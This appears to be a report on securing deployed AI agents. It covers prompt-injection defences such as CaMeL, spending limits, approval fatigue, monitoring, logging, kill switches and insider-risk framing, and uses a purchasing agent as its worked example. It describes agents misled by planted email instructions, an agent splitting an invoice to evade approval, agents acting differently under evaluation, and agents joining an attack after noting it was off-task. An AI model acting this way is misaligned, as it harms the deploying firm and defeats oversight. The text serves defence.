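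When the request arrives, the payment system confirms that the agent is still in the registry, that the token is unused, and that the amount and supplier match the token. If a manager withdrew the agent's access two minutes earlier, the payment fails. The request doesn't include a bank account number. The payment system takes the number from the supplier's record, which the agent can read but no longer edit.

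The sandbox allows connections only to the mail server, the supplier database, the payment system and the company that hosts the model. It blocks all others by default, so stolen prices can't leave the sandbox in the address of a web image. The NCSC describes four levels of network access, from unrestricted to no outside connection. The strictest level would require the manufacturer to run the model on its own computers. For agents that need to reach more sites than a list can cover, the NCSC suggests a proxy that holds unusual connections until a person approves them.

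Finally, the payment system checks how much the agent has already spent. The old set-up allowed $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day. If the manufacturer normally pays 12 invoices a day averaging $3,000, or $36,000 in total, a daily cap of $50,000 leaves room for a busy day and cuts the maximum daily loss by a factor of 48. The manufacturer also applies the $5,000 limit to each invoice, so the agent can no longer get around it by splitting a $9,200 invoice into two payments.

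The $4,600 payment passes all these checks and goes to the supplier. A forged email about a new bank account would have failed, because the agent can't edit the supplier's account and the payment request doesn't include an account. But someone has to build and maintain all these checks and limits for a single agent.

### Keeping outside text from choosing the action

Within these limits, a model that has read a stranger's email still chooses among the permitted actions, so the email could lead it to order 2,000 bearings that the factory doesn't need. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that can take values from outside text but don't let that text determine which steps they carry out. This resembles a parameterised database query, which treats a customer's input as data, such as a surname, and never runs it as a command.

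The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads outside text.

Suppose a planner asks a CaMeL agent to pay the latest bearing invoice if it matches the order. A privileged model reads only the planner's request and writes a short program:

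1. Find the latest invoice email.
2. Extract the order number and the amount.
3. Look up that order in the company's records.
4. If the amounts match, pay the supplier named in the order.

The privileged model never receives the email. A second, quarantined model reads it to fill in the order number and amount, but it has no tools and can't add a step to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels every value with its source and who may see it, and any value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against rules the deployer has written. One rule might allow a payment only if the supplier's name came from the company's own records. Another might forbid sending a quoted price to anyone except the supplier who quoted it.

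A hidden request in the email to change a bank account may completely fool the quarantined model. But that model can return only an order number and an amount, and the program has no step for editing accounts. If the model returns $4,900, the amounts don't match and the program doesn't pay. An attacker who knew the details of another unpaid order could still make the agent pay that one early, though the money would go to a genuine supplier.

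Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. In the first version of the paper, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with what they call provable security. In the revised version, it completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. CaMeL also processes nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

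CaMeL works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on the content of a message, such as a request to follow the instructions in a particular email. This is a serious drawback for the purchasing agent. To handle a factory closure, the privileged model would have to include a step for closures before any email mentioned one.

As long as the deployer has written the right rules, the security guarantee covers which steps run and where data goes, but not whether the data is true. If the quarantined model misreads a two-week closure as two months, the program will accept the wrong number, and the planning agent may still cut production.

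Later designs relax some of CaMeL's restrictions or adapt them to other work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to prevent untrusted text from causing an agent to take consequential actions. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model keep planning as it works but hides untrusted text from it and tracks where each value came from.

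*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model writes the whole plan in advance, including branches for different situations. This kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance on a standard benchmark, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker could also use a misleading screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch, without adding a step to the plan.

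A deployer can get much of the benefit without adopting CaMeL. The manufacturer's agent could read emails and suggest orders, while a fixed program handles payments using only order numbers and amounts. This works because paying invoices is routine, with few exceptions, but it would work less well for choosing suppliers.

### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, no person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Many companies have one clerk enter an invoice and another release the payment, so theft requires two people to cooperate. The manufacturer could let the purchasing agent prepare payments but require a second party to approve them, and allow only employees to change bank details.

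The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents distinct roles, such as reading and acting. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Multiple approvals make sense only if the approvers can catch each other's errors. Agents and approvers also need separate credentials, because an agent that can use an approver's account can approve its own payments.

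Two copies of one model are not independent approvers. Suppose the purchasing agent prepares a wrong payment once in 100 invoices, and a reviewer misses 1 percent of wrong payments. If their errors are independent, a wrong payment gets through once in 10,000 invoices. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses 60 percent of the agent's errors, one gets through about every 167 invoices. The reviewer then catches only 40 percent of wrong payments, compared with 99 percent if its errors were independent.

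Using a second copy of the same model as a check is less useful against planted instructions, because an email that fools the first copy will probably fool the second if both read it. It is more useful against erratic slips, such as a digit dropped on one run in fifty, since the second copy is unlikely to make the same slip at the same time. A model from another company may share fewer errors with the first, but its mistakes wouldn't be fully independent either.

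A second approver is more useful if it has different information from the first or uses a different method. An approver that sees the order, the delivery record and the amount, but never the email, can't follow an instruction in the email. For routine invoices, this approver can be a short program that compares the three. It can't judge an unusual invoice, so it should pass any mismatch to a person.

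### How carefully people approve requests

A person who understands purchasing can notice things that a rule misses, but only if they check what they are approving. NIST warns that frequent approval requests cause "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this with attacks that repeatedly send people login notifications until they accept one. NIST gives no measurements of the effect on agents' users, and the 93 percent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite doesn't show how carefully those users checked the requests.

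Older research on phones measured attention more directly. At the time, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. In an online survey, 3 percent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. An accounts clerk has more at stake and more training than someone installing a game, but in both cases the request interrupts something the user wants to finish, and approval is almost always harmless.

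Careful review also takes time. If checking an invoice, its order and its supplier takes two minutes, a clerk who reviews 20 payments an hour spends 40 minutes of that hour checking. At that rate, the agent saves little work. The manufacturer usually makes 12 payments a day, so the same review would take 24 minutes a day, which is much easier to justify. The manufacturer could reduce that time further by having a person check only invoices above $5,000, first payments to new suppliers, and cases where the records disagree.

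Technical limits can also reduce how many permission requests users get. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts in its coding agent by 84 percent in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. NIST mentions another approach, where the user approves a plan for the whole task instead of each action. That helps with approval fatigue, but the user can't judge in advance how the agent should respond to emails that arrive during the task.

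The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approver also needs to see the original records. An agent misled by a planted instruction may describe a fraudulent payment as routine in its summary, and even a careful manager who reads only that summary will approve it. Requests from an agent can also be a risk. NIST points out that an agent that asks its user for more information could ask for a password.

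### The joint guidance, the NCSC and NIST

The NCSC helped write the joint guidance of May 2026. It published its own interim advice on 20 August, after the incidents in which agents had broken into outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The advice is mainly for organisations that run highly autonomous agents.

| | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC advice, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Deployer decides how much autonomy and risk to accept |
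| Identity | Unique keys for each agent, listed in a registry | Unique identity, separate from any person's |
| Credentials | Issued when needed for high-impact actions | Shortest workable lifetime, possibly added by a proxy |
| Isolation | Separate agents where possible, especially high-risk ones | Always use a sandbox |
| Network | Human approval for outgoing connections if errors would be costly | Deny by default where possible |
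| Approval | Other agents for moderate stakes, with a person added for high stakes | A person approves, monitors or stays out, depending on the consequences |

The two documents largely agree on identity and credentials. The August advice is more specific about networks and adds that outsiders should be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, which would have helped Services Australia in the Medicare breach. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff can watch them. Both documents are provisional, and the NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace its own.

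Most of the measures in the table are long-standing security practices instead of ones specific to agents, which is Swift's complaint about an earlier NCSC post. Such practices would still have prevented much of the damage from the PocketOS deletion and the Salesloft thefts, which both involved old problems with tokens. They are weaker against prompt injection, for which designs such as CaMeL are more relevant.

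NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, consists mostly of questions. These include whether the information that identifies an agent should be permanent or last for only one task, and how companies should issue and revoke an agent's keys. NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April (NIST, 2026). Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a planned project to demonstrate solutions.

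NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", says the centre has released a summary of the comments but is still seeking views on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration would be the best result. Companies can replace shared, permanent keys without waiting for the project. NIST says existing standards, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a system for identifying software, already support narrow, short-lived credentials. Newer standards aim to preserve those limits when one agent passes work to another, so that an outside pricing agent, for example, would not inherit all of a finance agent's access.

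### Whether to use agents only for low-risk tasks

Besides limiting agents to low-risk tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the company could drop the task. An obvious objection to the low-risk rule is that it gives up much of an agent's value. Companies want agents to deal with customers, repair software and pay suppliers, all of which involve sensitive data or actions that are hard to reverse.

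That rule makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent ban, because the rest of the guidance is less restrictive. It describes how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them. It also recommends starting with low-risk work and expanding an agent's access gradually, and it bases its caution on the current state of standards and testing.

Following the advice for payments takes the manufacturer little staff time. The agent can still read emails, compare quotes and prepare all 12 daily payments, and a clerk can check and release them in 24 minutes. An agent that answers thousands of customers a day would need much more staff time, since a person would have to read every reply. Such a company has a stronger case for accepting some risk, especially if it can reverse a bad refund.

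It can also be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes the NCSC's Dave Chismon as saying that researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are. He was talking about automated cyber defence, but purchasing has the same problem. Correcting a supplier's address required permission that also covered bank details, and a mistake in recording a factory's closure cost the manufacturer an order, though both tasks seem harmless. A deployer should therefore judge a task by everything the agent's access would let it damage, who relies on its output, and whether anyone could undo the result.

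### The failures each control stops

| Control | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | An agent using all of an employee's access | Misuse of the agent's own access |
| Short-lived token for one task | Use of a forgotten token, as at PocketOS | Misuse during the task |
| Check at every call | Reliance on an outdated approval | A harmful request that meets the rules |
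| Sandbox | Use of stray files, keys and programs | Harm through the agent's proper tools |
| Blocked connections | Data sent to an unknown server | Data sent to an approved address |
| Spending and rate limits | Large or rapid losses | Small losses that continue for months |
| Plan fixed before reading outside text | Planted instructions that add a step | False values and misleading summaries |
| Independent approval | Errors that the approver can recognise | Shared errors and careless approval |

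The sandbox and spending limits also help against a compromised supplier by restricting what a poisoned component can do, though the component can still use whatever access the agent has inside the sandbox. Vetting suppliers reduces the chance that such a component gets in.

None of the controls deals fully with harm done through permissions the agent properly holds. A commenter on the NIST post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Suppose the purchasing agent overestimates demand and orders $4,000 of unneeded bearings from an approved supplier every week. The agent uses its own identity and a valid token, contacts only permitted systems, and stays well below the daily cap. The invoices match the orders and deliveries, so the approval program releases the money. After a year, the manufacturer has spent $208,000 on these bearings. It could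 prevent this by withdrawing the agent's permission to order bearings, but then a human buyer would have to order them.

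## Detecting, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

No limit stops the purchasing agent from ordering unneeded bearings, so the manufacturer will find out only if someone examines what the agent does. Companies have the same difficulty with employees who misuse legitimate access, and many use monitoring software to look for them.

### Monitoring people and monitoring agents

The software records what each employee's account usually does, such as which files it opens, from which computer and at what hours. It uses these records to form a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour, and alerts an analyst when new activity differs from the baseline by more than a set amount. For example, it sends an alert if a payroll clerk who normally opens 30 files a day downloads 3,000 on a Sunday night.

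Exabeam, which sells this kind of software, already applies it to laptops and servers as well as people. In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*, the company's chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, argues for extending it to agents.

Baselines work for staff partly because people's habits change slowly, but an agent's behavior can change overnight when its developer updates the model or its deployer rewrites the instructions. A new kind of request can also require a legitimate series of steps the agent has never taken before. Still, an agent with a narrow job is more regular than a person in some ways. The purchasing agent needs only email, supplier records, and the ordering and payment systems, so an attempt to open the payroll system would be a clear warning. Its baseline should therefore focus more on which systems it contacts and how much it spends than on the order of its steps.

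Login times and locations reveal less about agents than about people, because an agent may work all night, always from the same server. A thief who uses an agent's stolen token from another computer will still stand out, but an attacker who plants instructions in an email can misuse the agent without changing when or where it runs.

Monitoring also relies on each account having one user. If an agent works through a sales manager's account, the software learns a mixture of the manager's and the agent's habits, and a large download at 2 a.m. may look normal because the agent often works then. Giving the agent a separate identity solves this.

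Harm is harder to detect when it resembles the agent's usual work, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the misused procurement agent. If the purchasing agent has ordered too many bearings since its first week, the baseline includes the excess orders. The manufacturer would do better to compare the orders with the number of bearings the factory uses, which doesn't depend on the agent's past behaviour.

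An attacker working through an agent may look much like an agent pushing against its limits to finish a legitimate task, according to Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*. Baker advises looking at what happened before and after an attempt to gain access. For example, a change to a supplier's bank account is more suspicious if the agent has just read an outside email and a large payment to that supplier is due.

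### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of harmful actions finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,990 harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in 112 is correct.

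At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take 168 hours a day, the work of 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A company with fewer analysts would have to ignore most alerts or check them carelessly, and either way it would probably miss some of the nine.

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly helps. Reducing the rate of false alerts helps much more:

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
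|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

One option for the last row is to raise an alert only when two different detectors agree. If each catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they produce about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. But two detectors that rely on the same baseline will often make the same mistake.

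The company could also monitor only its most sensitive actions. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 actions move money or change bank details, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The original detector would then give about 7 true alerts and 10 false ones. One analyst could check them all in three hours, but the company would miss the two harmful actions outside this group.

A second AI model could also review the agent's work. Wilson says that checking every prompt this way might double a system's cost and add several seconds to each prompt. Having the second model review only the 1,009 flagged actions would add about 1 percent to the cost, but it wouldn't catch the harmful action that the detector missed.

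False alerts also make it risky to stop agents automatically. With the original detector, a company that halted an agent at every alert would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11 percent of respondents said their organisations automatically blocked an action that exceeded an agent's scope, while 38 percent required human approval and 24 percent required a log entry. Automatic blocking works best for precise rules that rarely block legitimate work, such as a ban on contacting the payroll system.

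### What a log has to contain

After an alert, an investigator has to work out what the agent did and why. For each action, the log needs at least six pieces of information:

| Information | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A named planner, or the agent that delegated the task | Whether a person ordered the action |
| Agent's identity | The purchasing agent, with its model version and instructions | Which other agents may have the same fault |
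| Inputs | The invoice email, the order and the delivery record | Whether false or planted text led to the action |
| Tool call | Pay the supplier $4,600 for a particular order | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission used | A token for one payment | Why the payment system allowed it |
| Result | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference number | What someone may need to undo |

When several agents contribute to one result, each record also needs the time and a task number that the agents pass to one another. An investigator looking into the misread factory closure could then start from the sales agent's warning to the customer, find the production plan that prompted it, and trace that plan back to the supplier's email. If the log left out the inputs, it would show only routine actions by three authorised agents.

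The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss payments that planning, retrieval and execution agents handle together. They recommend a unified log of the agents' exchanges, but warn that such logs grow very large and repetitive. Tools can also act outside the systems a company monitors, so the log should include the payment system's own record of each payment as well as the agent's report.

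The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. This would have stopped the agent in their earlier example from deleting firewall logs at a malicious employee's request.

Few companies seem to have complete records of what their agents do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84 percent said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent took. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, a security vendor. Only 12.5 percent said they could consistently trace an agent's work from the first instruction to the outcome, and more than 60 percent said they would need hours or days to reconstruct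 what an agent had done the day before.

Missing records can also make accidental failures take longer to diagnose. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), a network administrator describes a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. The administrator says finding the cause took "forever" because the company kept almost no records of accounts that belonged to software.

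### How to stop an agent

Suppose the manufacturer still has its original arrangement, in which the purchasing agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and a clerk discovers that the agent is paying forged invoices. Revoking the agent's credentials prevents it from logging in again, but a session that is already open may keep working. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session.

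Cutting the agent's network connection stops further requests, even in an open session, but it doesn't cancel work that another system has already accepted. If the agent has scheduled 30 payments for that evening, someone has to cancel them in the payment system. The agent may also have started sub-agents, which can run on other computers with their own credentials, so the manufacturer needs a record of which agent started which. The manufacturer also has to turn off any scheduler that would restart the agent the next morning.

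In the survey that Aembit commissioned, 49 percent of respondents said they controlled their agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, 42 percent by shutting down the computing environment where the agent ran, and 33 percent by changing its access rules in real time, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Shutting down the environment is thorough, but it can erase files and memory that would show what went wrong. If there is time, staff should cut the network connection, then copy the environment before shutting it down.

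Stopping an agent between two related steps can itself cause damage. Suppose the purchasing agent has to pay an invoice and then mark it as paid. If the manufacturer stops it after the payment but before the update, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a clerk or another agent may pay it again. A database can prevent this problem for changes to its own data by grouping them into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. That guarantee usually doesn't extend to a payment at a bank combined with an update in the manufacturer's own records.

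The manufacturer can reduce the risk of duplicate payments by giving every payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject any reference that has already been used. It could also let the agent finish its current step before stopping, which makes sense if the agent has been misspelling addresses. If the agent is paying forged invoices, the manufacturer should stop it immediately, because one duplicate payment costs at most $5,000, while another hour of fraud could cost $100,000.

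### How quickly companies respond

The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The officers estimated that it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. These figures cover incidents caused by people as well as agents.

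In 15 hours, the purchasing agent could make 300 payments of $5,000, totaling $1.5 million. If the manufacturer cut off the agent within minutes of detecting the problem, the loss would be about $700,000. Faster detection would reduce the loss further, but a spending limit would reduce it more than either a quick cutoff or faster detection. With a limit of $25,000 a day, the agent could lose at most $50,000, even if the 15 hours ran past midnight.

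That limit would hold up legitimate payments, since the manufacturer normally pays about $36,000 a day. The more practical limit of $50,000 would allow a loss of up to $100,000 across two days. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day could halve that maximum loss without delaying any more payments on a normal day.

Several surveys on how quickly companies can stop an agent have produced very different results. VentureBeat's small poll, which Inc. Russia describes, covered organisations with more than 100 employees. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) covers 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. The other figures come from Salt's survey, Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, and research for the security vendor Cequence described in Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

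| Survey | What organisations said they could do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, separate agent identities | Revoke access within minutes | 60% |
| VentureBeat, shared credentials | Revoke access within minutes | 33% |
| Cequence | Automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 32% |
| Okta | Revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% |
| Salt | Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% |
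| Gravitee | Revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |

The survey results differ partly because the questions differed. A company that can't stop an agent automatically may still have someone who can stop it manually in two minutes. But Gravitee's 6 percent within an hour is hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's 33 percent within minutes, even for companies with shared credentials. Probably the respondents came from different kinds of companies, or they interpreted "revoking access" differently.

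All the vendors in the table have an interest in showing that companies are unprepared. Okta sells identity management and Gravitee sells software for managing agents. Salt Security (2026) announced a product called Autonomous Defense on 28 October, the same month as its survey.

A plausible explanation for the 27-point gap in VentureBeat's comparison is that companies with shared credentials first have to find out which keys and accounts an agent uses. But the gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points even if the 102 respondents were a random sample split evenly between the two groups.

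None of these figures comes from timing companies as they stopped an agent. IT leaders' confidence can also be misleading. In a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware, nine in ten said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. The manufacturer could learn more from a drill in which it schedules harmless test payments, tells staff to stop the purchasing agent, and records how long payments continue.

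A fast response helps only when harm builds up over time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even revoking access within a minute would have been too late. A company would have needed to block the deletion beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

### What a company can undo

Backups can restore deleted or altered records, provided that the agent can't delete the backups too. They should therefore be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open. A company also has to keep them long enough to discover the damage. If the manufacturer keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers after six weeks that a bank account was changed, every remaining backup contains the criminal's account number. Restoring a whole database also removes legitimate changes made since the backup, so it is often better to restore only the damaged records.

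Delayed deletion gives staff time to notice a mistake. The system hides data when an agent deletes it but doesn't erase it until a waiting period has passed. The 48 hours that Railway now allows is much longer than the 15 hours in Trellix's survey. But if an agent deletes a database at 7 p.m. on Friday, the period ends at 7 p.m. on Sunday, before office staff return, so a company that doesn't monitor its systems at weekends needs a longer delay. The delay also doesn't help if the agent has permission to skip it.

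Some actions can't be erased but can be offset by a new action, called a compensating transaction. If the purchasing agent orders 2,000 unneeded bearings, the manufacturer can cancel the order or return the bearings for a refund. Returning them may cost money, and both the order and the refund stay in the accounts.

When an error has spread, each affected system may need its own correction. After the misread closure date, the manufacturer would have to correct the supplier's record, restore the production plan and write to the customer again. Starting with the supplier's record matters because the planning agent might otherwise reread the wrong date and cut production again. If the customer has already bought machines from a competitor, correcting the record won't recover the sale.

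An agent usually shouldn't have the permissions needed to reverse its own work. An agent that can issue refunds and cancel orders can do as much damage as one that can make payments and place orders, and a planted instruction could cause it to do so. A person or a separate program can make the corrections instead.

Other harm is permanent, such as the loss of money that a criminal has already withdrawn. The manufacturer can replace a stolen token, but it can't make a price list secret again after a competitor has seen it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to classify agents' actions by reversibility as well as by likelihood and impact, and to choose safeguards accordingly. The manufacturer could make more of its payments reversible by holding them before release. If it takes as long to respond as the companies in Trellix's survey, it would need to hold them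 for at least 15 hours.

### Who answers for the loss

If the purchasing agent pays a supplier's $4,600 to a criminal, the supplier will still expect its money, and the manufacturer may have to pay twice. Companies often haven't decided who inside the organisation is responsible for such a loss. Fewer than one in ten respondents to Gravitee's survey said their organisation had a named person formally accountable for its agents' behaviour. In Trellix's survey, 69 percent of CISOs worried about their own liability.

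Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security vendor Illumio, argues in an interview with Help Net Security that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the outcome, and the CISO for the agent's limits and how quickly staff can stop it. At the manufacturer, the head of purchasing would answer for a wrong payment, and the CISO for a failure to cut off the agent's access. This division is sensible because the head of purchasing gains from the agent's work and can decide which tasks to give it. Nandakumara says that Britain's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect financial firms to name a person accountable for AI outcomes.

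He also says that courts and regulators consistently hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible, and that "the vendor is never the answer". He names no case, but a Canadian decision supports the first part of his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's advice. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

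The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that moved money. It also addressed the airline's duty to a customer, not whether the airline could recover its loss from the chatbot's vendor. Nandakumara's "never" is therefore too strong. If an attacker breaks into one of the purchasing agent's connectors and diverts a payment, the manufacturer may still have to pay its supplier, but it may also have a claim against the connector's vendor. How much it recovers will depend largely on their contract.

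## Should agents be a distinct class of insider risk?

The manufacturer can't settle who manages the risks from its purchasing agent until it decides what kind of risk they are. It could treat the agent as software, as a supplier's product, as one more insider, or as something that needs a class of its own. The argument for a separate class has four premises:

1. Agents hold authorised access to an organisation's systems and data.
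2. Insider risk turns on harmful use of that access, not on intent.
3. Agents differ from people in ways that defeat measures built for people.
4. The existing categories of software fault, stolen account and supplier risk leave a gap.

The first two premises are sound, since agents hold credentials and the main official definitions include accidents. But they show only that an agent is an insider. A company could accept both and add agents to its list of insiders, alongside clerks, contractors and repair staff. The argument for a distinct class depends on the other two premises.

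*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) distinguishes agents from human insiders by intent. It attributes insider risk from agents to their autonomy, and traditional insider threats to human motivation and limited attention. Lack of intent can't set agents apart, because about half of recorded human incidents come from carelessness. The difference in attention is more useful, since a clerk who wants to misuse 300 supplier records has to find the time.

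### Which measures for people work on agents

Employers vet applicants because past conduct is some guide to future conduct. An agent has no criminal record or references from former managers, but its manufacturer can test it on the job's own tasks, with dummy suppliers and accounts, as often as it likes. Suppose the agent takes a harmful action in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a test of 30,000 tasks would reveal it at least once about 95 percent of the time. At two minutes a task, the larger test would take 1,000 hours, which is more than any employer could ask of a job applicant, but 100 copies of the agent running in parallel could finish it in ten hours.

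These figures hold only if the test tasks resemble real work and their outcomes are independent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that current tests only partly capture real conditions. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the test after every model update, because the earlier results would be out of date.

Deterrence doesn't work on an agent, because it has no salary or freedom to lose and usually starts each run without remembering the last. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is monitored might alter its behaviour, but the deployer would have to test that like any other instruction. The threat of dismissal still works on people, such as an employee tempted to connect the agent to the payroll system without permission. For the agent itself, the deployer has to rely on prevention, such as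 a payment limit.

Insider-risk teams also look for signs of grievance, such as a quarrel with a manager before a resignation. Agents show none of these signs, but many produce written reasoning that monitoring software can read before they act. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour. Written reasoning can be incomplete, so innocent text doesn't prove that an action is safe.

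Monitoring an agent this closely also raises fewer legal problems than monitoring a person. Help Net Security reports that privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents in Trellix's survey of chief information security officers (CISOs), named by 46 percent. Those limits mostly protect employees, but some still apply to monitoring agents, because an agent's records contain emails from employees and customers.

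Security training has to work differently for agents, because an agent usually doesn't retain a warning from one run to the next. Someone has to change its instructions, tools or model, and a deployer that rents the model depends on the developer to fix any problem it can't fix with new instructions.

In an access review, a manager checks who can open what and removes access that people no longer need. These reviews transfer well to agents and can even work better for them than for people. A buyer would soon object to requesting permission for every payment, but a program can issue an agent a new token each time without slowing it much. Agents need more frequent reviews, because an agent can gain a new tool in an afternoon, while a clerk's duties change slowly. The agencies therefore advise companies to compare their register of approved agents regularly with the agents actually running.

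Companies can remove an agent's access as they do a departing employee's, but the removal needs a different trigger. When a clerk resigns, the personnel department tells IT to close the account. An agent never resigns, and may keep working after its project has ended. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* warns of agents that still use the access of "someone who left in March". Credentials that expire when a job is complete solve most of this problem, and the checklist for departing staff can include any agents they set up. Removal can then be more thorough than it is for a clerk, who will still remember the price list. The manufacturer can delete its agent's memory, though perhaps not the copies that the model's supplier keeps.

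Agents defeat some, but not most, of the insider-risk measures built for people. Only deterrence and watching for grievances fail completely, and both mainly target malicious staff, who cause about a quarter of recorded incidents.

### Whether existing categories leave a gap

Many incidents involving agents fit familiar categories. Microsoft handled EchoLeak as a software flaw, with a tracking number and a patch. The Salesloft thefts were a supplier breach, and logging in with an agent's stolen token is account theft.

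The purchasing agent that splits a $9,200 invoice to avoid waiting for a manager is harder to classify. The payment software worked as designed, nobody stole the agent's credentials, and no supplier's system failed. But if a human buyer had split the invoice, the manufacturer would have called it insider risk. The existing insider category covers much of what the technical categories miss.

Agents still have a few features with no close human counterpart. A hundred copies of an agent can acquire the same flaw at the same time. An outside company trains the agent and can change its behaviour without the deployer's agreement. Ordinary insider-risk programmes have no procedure for either situation.

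Separating agents too sharply from people would also cause problems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with the British authority NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The safety case, for an organisation called RobotCorp, assumed that the AI was misaligned but omitted the possibility that it might influence employees, help malicious ones become more skilled, or open RobotCorp's systems to an outside attacker.

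The comparison describes a scheming AI as only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider, but the guidance on human insiders still revealed scenarios involving both people and AI that the safety case had missed. A company where one department investigates staff and another investigates agents could easily miss an employee who has persuaded an agent to delete logs.

### Apollo's case for changing government rules

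In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues made a policy case for US government agencies and contractors. They report that AI models now run on classified military networks, and that GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Most government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme written under them may not cover a model that leaks a classified document. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and say it may make AI models a greater risk than human staff, for whom programmes already exist.

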